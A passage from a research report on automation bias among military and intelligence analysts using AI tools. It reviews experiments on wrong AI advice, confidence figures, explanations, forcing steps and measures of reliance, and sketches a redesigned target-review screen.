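Staff had also deployed hundreds of thousands of agents on the platform by June, according to CDAO. A few days after CDAO gave that count, Stanley gave a figure of "more than 100,000" custom agents, which may reflect a stricter definition. Either way, independent testers have probably examined no more than a small share of them.

### Little evidence from working analysts

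One way to measure how much these assistants help or mislead analysts is to give them to some analysts and compare their work with that of colleagues without one. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, planned a similar test in a programme called REASON. The software is meant to suggest evidence an analyst has overlooked, including contrary evidence, and to point out strengths and weaknesses in the reasoning of her draft. In January 2023, IARPA planned to run the programme for nearly four years and have an independent team test whether the software led to better reports. IARPA's *REASON*, the official description of the programme, lists no results, and none appear to be public.

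The academic literature has the same gap. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a survey of research on AI for investigations that use public information, found no paper that tested whether AI support led to faster, more accurate or better calibrated decisions. It describes one evaluation, CyberThreat-Eval, that tested language models on three stages of analysts' workflow. The models could produce structured drafts in the earlier stages, when analysts sort alerts and search for more information, but none wrote final reports that analysts would accept on complex questions, such as who was behind a cyberattack. Newer models may do better, but testing only what they write would still not show whether analysts notice the mistakes in it.

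### The Wharton study

The most detailed recent evidence on how people treat a language model's wrong answers comes from members of the public solving puzzles. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments from the Wharton School with a total of 1,372 participants. Each person answered seven questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which an answer that comes quickly to mind is wrong. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

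Participants with AI access could open a chat window with GPT-4o on each question. Hidden instructions made the model give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random, with a short, confident explanation. Participants could ignore the chat, and they typed their own final answer.

The first experiment had 359 participants at a university laboratory. Those without AI got 45.8% of the questions right. Those with AI got 71.0% right when the AI was accurate and 31.5% when it was wrong. People with AI rated their confidence at 77% on average, compared with 65% for those without, and their confidence did not fall significantly when more of the AI's answers were wrong.

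In the second experiment, some of the 485 participants had 30 seconds per question. In the third, some of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they had been right. The table shows how often people adopted the AI's answer after opening the chat.

| Experiment and condition | Correct without AI | Right AI answers followed | Wrong AI answers followed |
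|---|---|---|---|
| 1: No time limit or payment | 45.8% | 92.7% | 79.8% |
| 2: No time limit | 46.9% | 80.3% | 74.6% |
| 2: 30-second limit | 32.6% | 67.4% | 72.3% |
| 3: No payment or feedback | 42.4% | 87.6% | 80.0% |
| 3: Payment and feedback | 64.2% | 92.2% | 57.7% |

The time limit made people less accurate, but there was no reliable evidence that it made them worse at telling right AI answers from wrong ones. It did make them less likely to recover from a wrong one. Across all the experiments combined, people under time pressure rejected the AI's wrong answer and found the right one in 6.2% of cases, about 12 percentage points less often than people without it. Time pressure also made accurate AI more valuable. When the AI was right, people under the limit who used the chat at least twice got 71.3% of questions right, compared with 34.0% for people who rarely or never used it.

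Payment and feedback raised the share of the AI's wrong answers that people rejected from 20.0% to 42.3%, and people also followed its right answers slightly more often. This is encouraging, because general suspicion of the AI would have made them reject more of its right answers. But even with both, people got only 45.5% of questions right when the AI was wrong, compared with 64.2% when they worked without it. Shaw and Nave tested payment and feedback only together, so it is unclear which helped.

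In the first experiment, the fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm than the figure of about 80%. The 80% covers only questions on which people chose to open the chat, which they did a little over half the time. Across all questions where the AI would have given a wrong answer, people opened the chat and followed it in about 42%. Many would also have made the same mistake alone, since the AI's wrong answer was the one people tend to give on these puzzles.

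The AI was also wrong on about half the questions, far more often than an organisation would tolerate. If people had made the same use of an assistant that was right 95% of the time, they would have averaged about 69%, compared with 45.8% on their own.

The puzzles only partly resemble intelligence work. Each has one correct answer, which anyone can check in a minute or two with simple arithmetic. An analyst judging a brigade's intentions may have to read for hours to check a claim and may never learn whether she was right. That suggests she would check less, and she could not get the instant feedback used in the third experiment. But she knows her subject, is trained to weigh sources and has colleagues who review her drafts. Shaw and Nave caution that the test captures only one form of reasoning and that they observed people only once. The study makes it plausible that analysts would follow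 fluent wrong answers, but it can't show how often.

### What designers can restrict

Designers can give the model a smaller role. IARPA compares REASON to a grammar checker and says that it isn't meant to write complete reports. The analyst reads the evidence and drafts her own assessment before the software comments on it, so she is well placed to judge its suggestions. A bad suggestion wastes a few minutes of her time. But she still has to read the 40 reports, which removes most of the time saving. She might also take a lack of comments as a sign that her draft is sound, much as some Centcom staff reportedly expected Maven to flag outdated records.

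Designers can also tie answers to retrieved sources. The software searches a set of documents, then gives the most relevant passages to the model, which writes an answer that cites them. The user can open each passage, so invented sources are easier to catch. But the citations don't show what the search missed, and a real passage may not support the sentence that cites it. An assistant that answers only from retrieved documents also can't use much of what the model learned in training, some of which may be correct and useful.

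*GroundWork* (2026) describes a more demanding version. The tool takes two opposed judgements, retrieves evidence relevant to either, and shows in a table how each piece bears on both. One example used evidence from five public assessments to examine whether a gap in the supply chain for rare-earth magnets would close within five years. Neither judgement had good support, which a single fluent answer could easily have hidden. Much of the evidence described current shortages, which would exist whether or not the gap was going to close.

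Such a table also makes it harder for the user's own view to shape the result, because the software has to look for evidence on both sides. But studying a table is less convenient than reading a direct answer, and the analyst also has to check how the software classified the evidence. The example doesn't show how well analysts do that.

The narrowest option is an assistant that answers questions on one subject and refuses the rest. The Army has built a chatbot for recruiters, Staff Sgt. Star, which draws on a curated set of approved procedures and guidance. A recruiter can ask which waiver an applicant needs, and testers can check the answer against the rules. If designers also make such a chatbot decline questions its documents don't cover, they restore something like a fixed scope. The chatbot then can't answer the unforeseen questions for which a general assistant is most useful, and it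 will probably refuse some legitimate questions that are oddly worded. Users can also take refused questions to GenAI.mil, so limiting one tool does little if an unrestricted one is available on the same computer.

The right restrictions depend on how serious a mistake would be. A general assistant and a quick read are enough for a memo about office parking. If an analyst is preparing a warning that a brigade is about to attack, it would be safer to let the software translate and sort the reports, have her read them and write down her judgement, and only then ask the model for evidence against it. This might save her one hour instead of six, but the extra time seems justified when the warning could lead a government to mobilise.

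## What the interface can do: confidence, explanations and forcing steps

Most of an analyst's tasks don't justify hours of reading before she sees the software's answer, so designers have looked for quicker ways to get people to check the answers that need it. They can show the tool's confidence level, explain its answer, or add a forcing step, which makes users think or commit to a judgement before they can accept a recommendation.

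### Confidence figures

The confidence percentage beside each label should help the analyst decide where to spend her time. In a hypothetical example, a detector labels 1,000 vehicles using only two confidence levels.

| Stated confidence | Labels | Right if the tool is calibrated | Right in snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 700 | 679 | 490 |
| 57% | 300 | 171 | 150 |
| **All labels** | **1,000** | **850** | **640** |

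If the tool is calibrated, 150 of its 1,000 labels are wrong, and 129 of those are among the 300 low-confidence ones. The analyst can therefore see 86% of the errors by checking only those 300. A tool that put 85% on every label would also be calibrated, since 850 of the labels are right, but she would have no reason to check one label before another. If she checked 300 at random, she would see only about 45 of the errors.

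Real models' confidence scores often need correcting before they are useful. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) used a language model to judge whether product reviews were positive or negative. Its confidence scores were poorly calibrated, which is common with neural networks, so they corrected the scores by comparing them with the model's results on reviews whose answers they knew. After the correction, in each of two sets of 50 reviews, seven of the model's eight errors were among the 25 reviews with the lowest confidence scores. A person who checked only those 25 would have missed the eighth error, which had a high score.

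A correction of this kind works only for cases like those the developers used to make it. In snow, the invented detector still reports 97% confidence in 700 labels, but only 490 of them are right. The analyst's screen looks the same as before, but the detector now makes 360 errors in all, and she sees only 42% of those errors when she checks the 300 low-confidence labels.

Hughes, Carter and colleagues (2024), in *AI and Strategic Decision-Making*, cite research in which machine-learning models got worse over time in 91% of cases, as new data diverged from the training data. They also describe how a model's confidence can rise without good reason. Suppose a model predicts launchers in one valley, so an agency photographs that valley more often. If the agency's engineers update the model with the new images, its confidence may rise even though it is no better at finding launchers elsewhere.

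Developers can train several models and treat disagreement between them as a warning. They can also tell users, for example, that nobody has tested a detector in snow, which may be more useful than a percentage. A language model can write that it is 90% sure, but it generates that figure in the same way as the rest of its answer, so developers need to test such figures against known cases too.

It is harder to say how much a confidence figure improves people's decisions. In the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, people who saw the AI's answer and its confidence classified 89% of beer reviews correctly, compared with 84% for the AI alone and 82% for people alone. But no group saw the answer without the confidence figure, so the benefit may have come from the answer itself. The 2025 fact-checking experiment by Agarwal and colleagues has the same limitation, although the figure did not add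 to the time its participants took.

### Conveying uncertainty to senior readers

Ministers and senior officials rarely see a tool's screen. They read an assessment by an analyst, who has to decide how much of the tool's uncertainty to pass on. Britain's Joint Intelligence Organisation and its signals-intelligence agency, GCHQ, commissioned CETaS, the security research centre at the Alan Turing Institute, to study this problem. Over seven months in 2023 and 2024, Hughes and colleagues spoke to 30 analysts and officials in interviews and focus groups. They also ran an exercise that gave 16 senior officials a fictional election-security problem and assessments based on the output of an imaginary but technically plausible classifier.

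The officials examined these assessments much more closely than they normally would other intelligence. They generally trusted AI more to identify an event than to explain what had caused it, and they wanted corroboration from other sources before taking serious action. A few asked how developers had trained and evaluated the model. Officials with technical knowledge led the conversation, leaving others out of parts of it. One participant who knew little about AI said, "I just didn't feel confident enough to make a decision."

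This looks more like algorithm aversion than over-reliance. An interface full of warnings could make such readers ignore good intelligence. However, the officials may have been more careful because they knew researchers were watching them, and the exercise drew their attention to AI. Normally, they may read an assessment without knowing that a model contributed to it. Most people in the study thought a finished assessment often needed to state only that AI had been involved, because the analyst remains responsible for judging the tool's reliability.

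Hughes and colleagues propose simplifying the technical detail in stages. The analyst starts with measures such as the model's error rates and the origin of its training data. She summarises these as the model's accuracy and past consistency, then combines the two into one rating of "statistical confidence". The rating helps her choose from the standard terms for likelihood and confidence that British assessments already use, which serve much the same purpose as those in Directive 203. Readers who want more detail can ask for a technical annex or attend a short expert briefing just before they meet to decide.

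This approach suits readers with such varied knowledge. The Covid-19 Inquiry heard that Boris Johnson had struggled as prime minister to understand key terms, statistics and charts, and more percentages would not have helped him. But a single rating can hide the reason for doubt. A model that is 90% accurate but erratic might get the same rating as one that is steady at 80%. Past consistency is also weak evidence of how a model will perform in the first week of a new conflict. A plain sentence about anything unusual, such as "nobody has tested this model on ships of this type", would give a minister something to ask about.

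### Explanations

With an explanation, the user also sees a reason for the answer. The software might highlight the words in a report, or the part of an image, that most influenced the result. Designers hope that a wrong answer will come with a bad reason, and that the user will notice.

Bansal and colleagues tested this with beer reviews, book reviews and logic questions from the American law school entrance test. They chose examples on which the AI was about as accurate as people. In earlier experiments the AI had been much more accurate than people, so anything that made participants follow it raised their scores. The researchers recruited 1,626 people, screened out those who failed practice questions, and paid the rest for correct answers. Some participants saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, which was highlighted text for the reviews and a short written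 argument for the logic questions.

The explanations made no significant difference to overall accuracy on any task. With beer reviews, people got 88% right with highlights supporting the AI's answer and 89% right without them. On the beer reviews and logic questions, such explanations tended to make people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. But on the book reviews, explanations improved people's results by about 5% when the AI was wrong, perhaps because most people could spot those errors unaided.

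Better explanations did not help much either. In the review tasks, people gave no more correct answers with highlights chosen by one of the researchers than with highlights chosen by software. The team also tried showing evidence for both possible answers whenever the AI was unsure. People then agreed with the AI less often in those cases, as intended, but they still had to work out the right answer, and their accuracy did not improve significantly.

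Participants still liked the explanations. In the beer task, 70% of those who saw the researcher's highlights, which showed both sides in doubtful cases, found the AI's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only the confidence figure. An armed force that chose between tools by asking its analysts which they preferred might therefore pay for explanations that make no difference to their accuracy.

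In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) found that explanations do help in some conditions. Participants had to say which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, about as often as people working alone. Some participants also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze, and whenever the AI was wrong, this route went through a wall.

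In small and medium-sized mazes, the highlighted route made no clear difference. In the largest, a grid of 50 by 50 squares, people who saw it accepted fewer wrong suggestions. The researchers' explanation is that the route saves little effort in a small maze, which is easy to solve anyway, but a lot in a large one, where following a coloured line is much easier than solving the maze. They had predicted a benefit in the medium mazes too, so the saving in effort may have to be large before people change what they do.

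The format of the explanation also affected how many wrong answers people accepted. When the software gave the same route in words ("left, up, right"), people accepted more wrong answers than with highlights, and about as many as with no explanation. When the route turned blue after crossing a wall, nobody accepted a wrong answer. Only 15 people saw that version, with three wrong answers each, so people using it could still accept a few per cent of wrong answers. In a separate experiment, people also accepted fewer wrong answers when each correct maze earned them 50 cents instead of one cent. This fits Shaw and Nave's finding on payment and feedback.

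### Do the two results conflict?

Explanations mostly don't make an AI's answer easier to check. Participants took about 17 seconds on a product review, so highlighting a few words could not save them much effort. A logic question took about a minute, but participants had to think it through anyway to judge whether a two-sentence argument about it was sound. Vasconcelos and colleagues similarly argue that checking the earlier study's explanations took about as much effort as doing the task, so there was little reason to expect the explanations to reduce over-reliance.

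Effort does not explain everything. If it did, a useless explanation would leave people no worse off, as the written directions did in the mazes. Yet in two of the three tasks that Bansal and colleagues used, people did worse with explanations when the AI was wrong. The content of the explanations may explain the difference, since a well-written argument for a wrong answer can be convincing in a way that a list of directions is not. The mazes also made errors unusually easy to spot, because every wrong answer showed a line drawn through a wall, whereas a real tool's errors may not be so visible.

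Suppose a targeting tool labels a building as a barracks and explains that the official database lists it as one. The explanation is true and an analyst can confirm it in seconds, but it doesn't help if the database is out of date, as it was for the school in Minab. A more useful explanation would show the analyst something that could prove the label wrong, such as side-by-side satellite images of the building from ten years ago and last week. A tool that forecasts an enemy commander's intentions may have nothing comparable to show.

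Later research seems to support this cautious view. In *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, Romeo and Conti (2025) review 35 studies published between 2015 and April 2025. They conclude that explanations may make a system more acceptable to users but often fail to improve their accuracy or reduce automation bias. They see more promise in designs that get people to verify the output themselves. Much of the period they cover predates the wide use of language models, so the review provides less evidence on whether people check the long, fluent explanations these models write.

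### Forcing steps

Forcing steps come from fields such as medicine and aviation, and include checklists and pauses before a diagnosis. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three forcing steps for AI advice with 199 people recruited online. In one, participants answered before seeing the AI's advice and could then change their answer. In another, they waited 30 seconds for the advice, and in the third, they saw it only if they clicked a button.

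Participants looked at a photograph of a meal, found the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the ingredient correctly 75% of the time. The table compares the forcing steps, taken together, with ordinary designs that showed the AI's advice and explanation immediately. The effect size, Cohen's d, is the difference between the two groups in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

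| Outcome | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Forcing step | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrong: person found the right ingredient | 49% | 8% | 27% | 0.66 |
| AI wrong: person chose the AI's ingredient | – | 64% | 48% | 0.36 |
| All questions: person found the right ingredient | 42% | 56% | 57% | 0.03 |
| All questions: person also chose the best replacement | 17% | 35% | 33% | 0.03 |

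The forcing steps more than tripled the share of the AI's errors that people corrected, to 27%. People working without AI answered 49% of the questions the AI got wrong correctly, so the forcing steps only partly undid the harm of being told the wrong answer. The steps made no significant difference to accuracy over all questions.

If people corrected more of the AI's errors but did no better overall, they probably made less use of its right answers. The published averages imply that, when the AI was right, people found the right ingredient about 67% of the time with forcing steps and 72% when they saw its advice immediately. On those figures, using forcing steps for every case would lower overall accuracy once the AI was right more than about 79% of the time. If a person's mistake does ten times as much harm when the AI is wrong as when it is right, the steps remain worthwhile until the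 AI is right about 97% of the time. Both thresholds depend on rounded averages and could be well off, but they suggest that the same step could be worth having for proposed attacks and a waste of time for routine vehicle labels.

Acceptance was also a problem. Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex than the ordinary ones (2.95 compared with 2.64 on a five-point scale). Average trust and preference were slightly lower too, though these differences were not statistically significant. Yet people did best with these designs when the AI was wrong. If analysts respond in the same way, their complaints about a forcing step may be a poor reason to remove it, though a unit that can choose its own software may remove it anyway.

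Buçinca and colleagues found no significant difference between the three versions in performance or ratings, so designers might as well choose by how much time each takes. A 30-second wait before each of 1,000 recommendations would add more than eight hours, whereas clicking a button takes a second. But a button is the easiest to bypass, because a busy analyst may get into the habit of clicking it as soon as each case opens.

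The benefit also depended on the person. Among participants who said they enjoyed hard thinking, the share who chose the AI's wrong ingredient fell from 77% to 57%. Among the others, it fell from 50% to 37%, which was not statistically significant. The participants who enjoyed hard thinking also trusted and liked the forcing designs less. Intelligence analysts may well resemble them, since hard thinking is much of their job. Buçinca and colleagues suggest using forcing steps only in the few cases where they are likely to improve the decision, chosen partly by how uncertain the AI is. That would annoy people less, but errors the AI made with confidence would get through, as they do under Agarwal and colleagues' deferral rule.

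A dissertation on military cyber intelligence tested similar ideas in a setting closer to analysts' work. Its 156 participants worked on cases involving intercepted signals, imagery or public sources. Some had to answer adversarial questions, which challenge a conclusion. Others considered alternative scenarios, used aids for reasoning about probability, or had no help. Adversarial questioning worked best, raising accuracy by 13 percentage points compared with no help, and the benefit was greater when the evidence was ambiguous.

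This is encouraging for designers because the gain was in overall accuracy, which the forcing steps in the meal experiment did not improve. But the effect size was 1.30, about twice the largest in the table above, with only about 39 people in each group. Very large effects in small experiments often shrink when someone repeats them, so the result is a good reason to run a larger trial with working analysts, who could answer the same questions with and without the challenge.

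### Friction in conversations with language models

Research from 2025 and 2026 has applied the same idea to language models, often under the name "friction". *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) studies forcing steps for people who write with AI. It repeats a warning from earlier work that too much disruption can increase mental effort, worsen performance or reduce trust.

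DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has funded work on friction directly. Its *Friction for Accountability in Conversational Transactions* explains that companies have an incentive to make their models effortless to use, and that people may then accept the output without thinking through the consequences. One team in the programme, described by the University of Maryland, aims to build software that infers each side's assumptions from a conversation, then alerts the user to hidden drawbacks and proposes a change of course. In a conversation about an armoured brigade, for example, it might point out that the analyst had asked only for evidence of an attack.

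Another team in the programme has produced some results. İnan, Sicilia and colleagues (2025) argue in *Better Slow than Sorry* that conversations without friction encourage uncritical reliance on AI, and they classify ways of slowing a conversation down, such as revealing an assumption. According to the paper's project page, adding friction helped software complete more tasks in two standard tests, one based on written conversations about tasks such as booking hotels and the other on a simulated household. This is useful, but it doesn't show that friction helps people reject wrong answers. Dey, Sun and colleagues (2025) address over-reliance more directly in *Know Your Mistakes*. They propose an "accountability model" for assistants that carry out tasks, because users tend to accept these assistants' suggestions even when the suggestions are wrong.

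So far, this newer work extends the case for forcing steps more than it tests it. The best evidence that they make people catch more errors is still the 2021 experiment. Its AI was simulated, so its results don't depend on how good models were at the time. They may still depend on the form of the advice. A wrong ingredient is one item on a short list, whereas an error in a two-page draft can be a single phrase, and asking the analyst for her own view first would not necessarily lead her to it.

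### A review screen, redesigned

An analyst reviewing a proposed target on an ordinary screen might see a satellite image, a box labelled "barracks", a confidence of 94% and buttons to accept or reject the label. She can accept it in a couple of seconds. The table shows a version of the screen that combines the features above. The times are assumed, and a designer would have to measure them.

| Step | What the analyst sees and does | Extra time per target |
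|---|---|---|
| **First judgement** | She sees the image without the label and records "military", "civilian" or "can't tell" | 20 seconds |
| **Age of evidence** | The label and its confidence appear, with the date of each source: database entry, 2014; image, last week | 10 seconds |
| **Contrary evidence** | She reads what speaks against the label, such as a new fence or a clinic on a public map, and which sources the software searched | 30 seconds |
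| **Disagreement** | If her first judgement differs from the label, she writes down why she kept or changed it (two minutes, in one case out of ten) | 12 seconds on average |
| **Total** | | **72 seconds** |

The analyst's first judgement is less independent than it looks, because software or a colleague has already proposed every site in the queue as a target, so the analyst can guess what the label will say. Adding one ordinary building for every ten targets would make that guess less reliable and add about two seconds per target.

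Dates could also lose their effect if many are old, as on the strike list for Iran. The screen could instead show the oldest source the label depends on next to the newest image of the site, so that the user can compare them. In Minab, the images would have shown a fence between the school and the base.

The list of contrary evidence carries the greatest risk, because an analyst can mistake an empty list for clearance, so the screen names the sources the software searched. Palantir's new functions for rechecking targets might supply part of the list. Expectations should be modest, though, because in Bansal and colleagues' study, people who saw evidence for both answers became more doubtful but no more accurate. An analyst in doubt should be able to hold the target and request new imagery as easily as she can accept the target.

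Spending 74 seconds on each of 1,000 targets a day would take about 21 hours of staff time. The cell of 20 people described earlier has about 14 minutes for each target, so the screen would take up about 9% of that time. At 5,000 targets a day, the cell would have less than three minutes for each target and the screen would take up 43% of it. Analysts under that much pressure might click "can't tell" just to get to the next step.

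## Measuring reliance in experiments

Whether such a screen is worth 74 seconds per target depends on how many more wrong labels analysts catch with it, and how many more correct labels they reject. To measure this, researchers need to know what people would have answered alone, what the tool recommended and what people finally decided. Asking people how much they trust the tool, or counting their right answers, is easier but doesn't show whether they rely on it too much.

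### What questionnaires and accuracy miss

In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) asked 200 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Participants gave a first answer on each of 16 reviews, saw a model's prediction and could then change their answer. Half also saw highlights on the words that had most influenced the prediction.

The highlights changed participants' behaviour, but their reported trust was almost the same. When participants' first answer was wrong and the model was right, those with highlights switched to the right answer in 38.9% of cases, compared with 29.6% for those without, a difference that was only just significant (p = 0.05). Average trust on the questionnaire was 4.40 out of 7 with highlights and 4.45 without. Final accuracy did not differ significantly either (56.3% with highlights and 53.9% without).

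Trust is an attitude and reliance is an action, so a person can have one without the other. Schemmer and colleagues give the example of a customer who distrusts a bank adviser but decides that the advice is still the best option. Questionnaires provide some information about reliance. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who said they relied more on an AI system also followed its advice more often. The correlation was 0.425, so their answers accounted for about 18% of the variation in how often they followed the advice. Such a correlation, however strong, does not show whether the advice they followed was right.

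Overall accuracy has a different weakness, because people with quite different habits can get the same score. In an invented example, Anna and Ben label the same 100 images "launcher" or "truck". Each writes down a first answer, sees the tool's label and gives a final answer. Their first answers are identical, and 70 are right. The tool gets 80 right.

| First answer | Tool's label | Images | Anna switches | Ben switches |
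|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 55 | 0 | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | 15 | 15 | 5 |
| Wrong | Right | 25 | 25 | 15 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 5 | 0 | 0 |

Anna adopts the tool's label every time, while Ben adopts it in 20 of the 40 cases where he and the tool disagree. Both get 80 answers right. The dependency ratio that Di Santi and Florida propose, which divides the tool's accuracy by the accuracy of the person and tool together, is 1 for both.

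### Counting what people do with advice

The usual behavioural measures all come from counts like these.

| Measure | Calculation | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Switching rate** | Changed answers ÷ all answers | 40/100 = 40% | 20/100 = 20% |
| **Wrong advice followed** | Final answers that match a wrong label ÷ all wrong labels | 20/20 = 100% | 10/20 = 50% |
| **Right advice rejected** | Final answers that differ from a right label ÷ all right labels | 0/80 = 0% | 10/80 = 12.5% |
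| **Relative AI reliance** | Wrong first answers changed to the tool's right one ÷ wrong first answers where the tool was right | 25/25 = 100% | 15/25 = 60% |
| **Relative self-reliance** | Right first answers kept against a wrong label ÷ right first answers where the tool was wrong | 0/15 = 0% | 10/15 = 67% |

The switching rate is the easiest measure to collect, but it counts Ben's 15 improvements and five new mistakes in the same way. The share of wrong advice followed is closer to what a commander wants to know. However, Ben's 50% includes five images he had got wrong before he saw the tool's label, so the tool didn't mislead him on those.

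Schemmer and colleagues devised the last two measures to deal with this problem. Both measures leave out every case in which the person's first answer and the advice agree, because nobody can tell from such a case whether the person relied on the tool or on their own judgement. A perfect user would score 100% on both, but Schemmer and colleagues don't expect anyone to do so in practice, since some of a tool's errors follow no pattern that a person could spot.

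Researchers need both measures because a design can improve one and worsen the other. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples led to higher relative AI reliance than explanations based on features alone, but lower relative self-reliance than no explanation. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) combines the two kinds of case by dividing the rate at which people adopt right advice by the rate at which they adopt wrong advice. Ben's ratio is 60% ÷ 33%, or 1.8. Anna's is 1, because she adopts right and wrong advice equally often.

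The terms vary between research groups. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) compares several schemes. When someone replaces their own wrong answer with the tool's correct one, one scheme calls this "appropriate reliance" and another calls it "beneficial over-reliance". An armed force comparing figures from two suppliers would benefit from asking for the counts behind them.

These measures also have two practical drawbacks. They require a first answer, and asking for one is a forcing step, so an experiment may find less over-reliance than the same tool would cause if it showed its label at once. They also require many cases of wrong advice. A tool that was right 95% of the time would mislabel only five of 100 images. Schemmer and colleagues' model was 86% accurate, but they chose reviews on which it was right only half the time. People who see that many errors may become warier than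 users of a good tool would be.

### Too much reliance, or the wrong cases?

Anna and Ben lose accuracy for different reasons, which affects how to help them. Suppose 20 of the 40 disagreements involve images taken in clear weather, and the tool is right in 18 of those. The other 20 involve images showing snow, and the tool is right in only seven. Someone who knew this would follow the tool in clear weather and her own judgement in snow. She would get 31 of the 40 right, and 86 of the 100 images overall.

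Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, use an ideal decision-maker of this kind as a benchmark. Their method compares five quantities:

- **Reliance level:** the share of disagreements in which the person adopts the tool's answer.
- **R₀, the baseline:** the better of two simple policies, always following the tool or always following oneself. Here it is 80.
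- **R, the benchmark:** the best expected score from choosing case by case with the information available. Here it is 86.
- **Rᵐ:** the best expected score for someone with the same reliance level as the real person, who chooses perfectly which cases to follow.
- **B:** the real person's score.

The gap between R and B then splits into two parts:

**Reliance loss = (R − Rᵐ) ÷ (R − R₀)**

**Discrimination loss = (Rᵐ − B) ÷ (R − R₀)**

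| | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance level (ideal: 50%) | 100% | 50% |
| Rᵐ | 80 | 86 |
| B | 80 | 80 |
| Reliance loss | 6 ÷ 6 = 100% | 0 ÷ 6 = 0% |
| Discrimination loss | 0 ÷ 6 = 0% | 6 ÷ 6 = 100% |

Anna follows the tool too often. Ben follows it exactly as often as he should, but in the wrong cases, so he needs to know about the snow. Advising him to trust the tool more or less would not help.

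The method also avoids judging people by luck. Anna follows the tool in all 20 clear-weather disagreements and is wrong in two. Those two errors lower her relative self-reliance score, although following the tool was sensible because it was right nine times in ten in clear weather. She over-relies on the tool only in snow.

Guo and colleagues applied the method to earlier experiments, including the law-school questions that Bansal and colleagues had used to test explanations. Participants relied on the AI more than was ideal, but this lowered their performance only slightly. Most of the loss came from accepting its advice on the wrong questions. If analysts behave similarly, telling them where the software tends to fail will help more than a general warning against trusting it.

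In another experiment, on detecting fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little from using the participants' judgements as well. An experiment like that can't show whether a design helps people add anything to the AI's judgement. In a third experiment, people predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested, and did better when they gave a probability than when they had to answer yes or no, so it might be worth asking analysts for a probability before they press "accept" or "reject".

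The benchmark is the weak point because it depends on what a person could have known, and real cases rarely divide as clearly as snow and clear weather. In their main analysis, Guo and colleagues used an upper limit that treats the outcome of each case as knowable. In the example, this would raise the benchmark from 86 to 95, the number of images on which either the person or the tool was right at first. Nobody could reach that score without knowing the answers, so it can make people look worse at telling good advice from bad than they are. Guo and colleagues report that a more cautious estimate supported the same conclusions.

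### Nine countries and a curve

The largest experiment on automation bias in a military task measures reliance mainly by the switching rate. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) gave an aircraft-identification task to 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell their own side's aircraft from an enemy's by shape and practised five times with feedback. They then identified ten aircraft with some features hidden, under time limits of seven or ten seconds.

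After most answers, participants received a recommendation, supposedly from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomised whether the recommendation was right. They also varied whether the adviser was described as having "undergone extensive testing and training" or as still going through it.

Horowitz and Kahn scored each person's AI background from 0 to 1, combining knowledge, familiarity and experience. In their statistical model, the chance of switching after advice from the algorithm was 20% for people with the lowest scores, 25% for people further up the scale and 16% for those at the top. They see this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. On this account, complete beginners distrust AI, people with some knowledge trust it too much, and experts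 come closer to the right level of trust.

The account is plausible, but the curve is weak evidence for it because it includes switches to both right and wrong advice. A fall from 25% to 16% could mean that experts reject more bad advice, or that they reject more advice of every kind. A chart in the appendix is more useful. Among people who had done badly in practice, the share of switches that corrected a mistake rather than introducing one rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as AI background increased, which suggests better judgement about when to take advice.

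The right-hand end of the curve is also based on few people. Only 25 participants answered both questions about AI correctly, and about three-quarters of all participants scored below 0.31 on the background index. The modelled curve peaks at about 0.42 using the published coefficients, but in the raw averages, switching peaks nearer the middle of the sample. The 16% appears to be the model's prediction for a score of 1, but the highest recorded score was 0.86. For that score, the same coefficients give about 19%, roughly the same as for complete beginners.

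People who were better at the task also switched less often. After advice from the algorithm, people who had got every practice aircraft wrong changed their answers more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for people who had got them all right. This matters for the next experiment because one of its two groups was much better at recognising aircraft than the other.

### What the West Point percentages measure

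The West Point study described at the beginning of this report repeated this experiment. Kahn and colleagues surveyed the 236 cadets in May 2025 and drew their 702 members of the public from the nine-country survey, choosing people aged 25 or younger who had attended university. The analysis covers only the easier trials, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to work out the right answer themselves.

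The paper also reports lower rates for following wrong advice, 9.0% for the public and 3.9% for the cadets. These differ from the 18.2% and 8.3% given earlier because the two pairs of rates have different numbers of trials as their denominators.

| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Trials counted | 1,592 | 516 |
| Switched to wrong advice | 143 (9.0%) | 20 (3.9%) |
| Did not switch when the advice was right | 718 (45.1%) | 229 (44.4%) |
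| Trials with wrong advice, if it was wrong half the time | 796 | 258 |
| **Wrong advice followed, as a share of those** | **18.0%** | **7.8%** |
| The paper's modelled rate for wrong advice | 18.2% | 8.3% |

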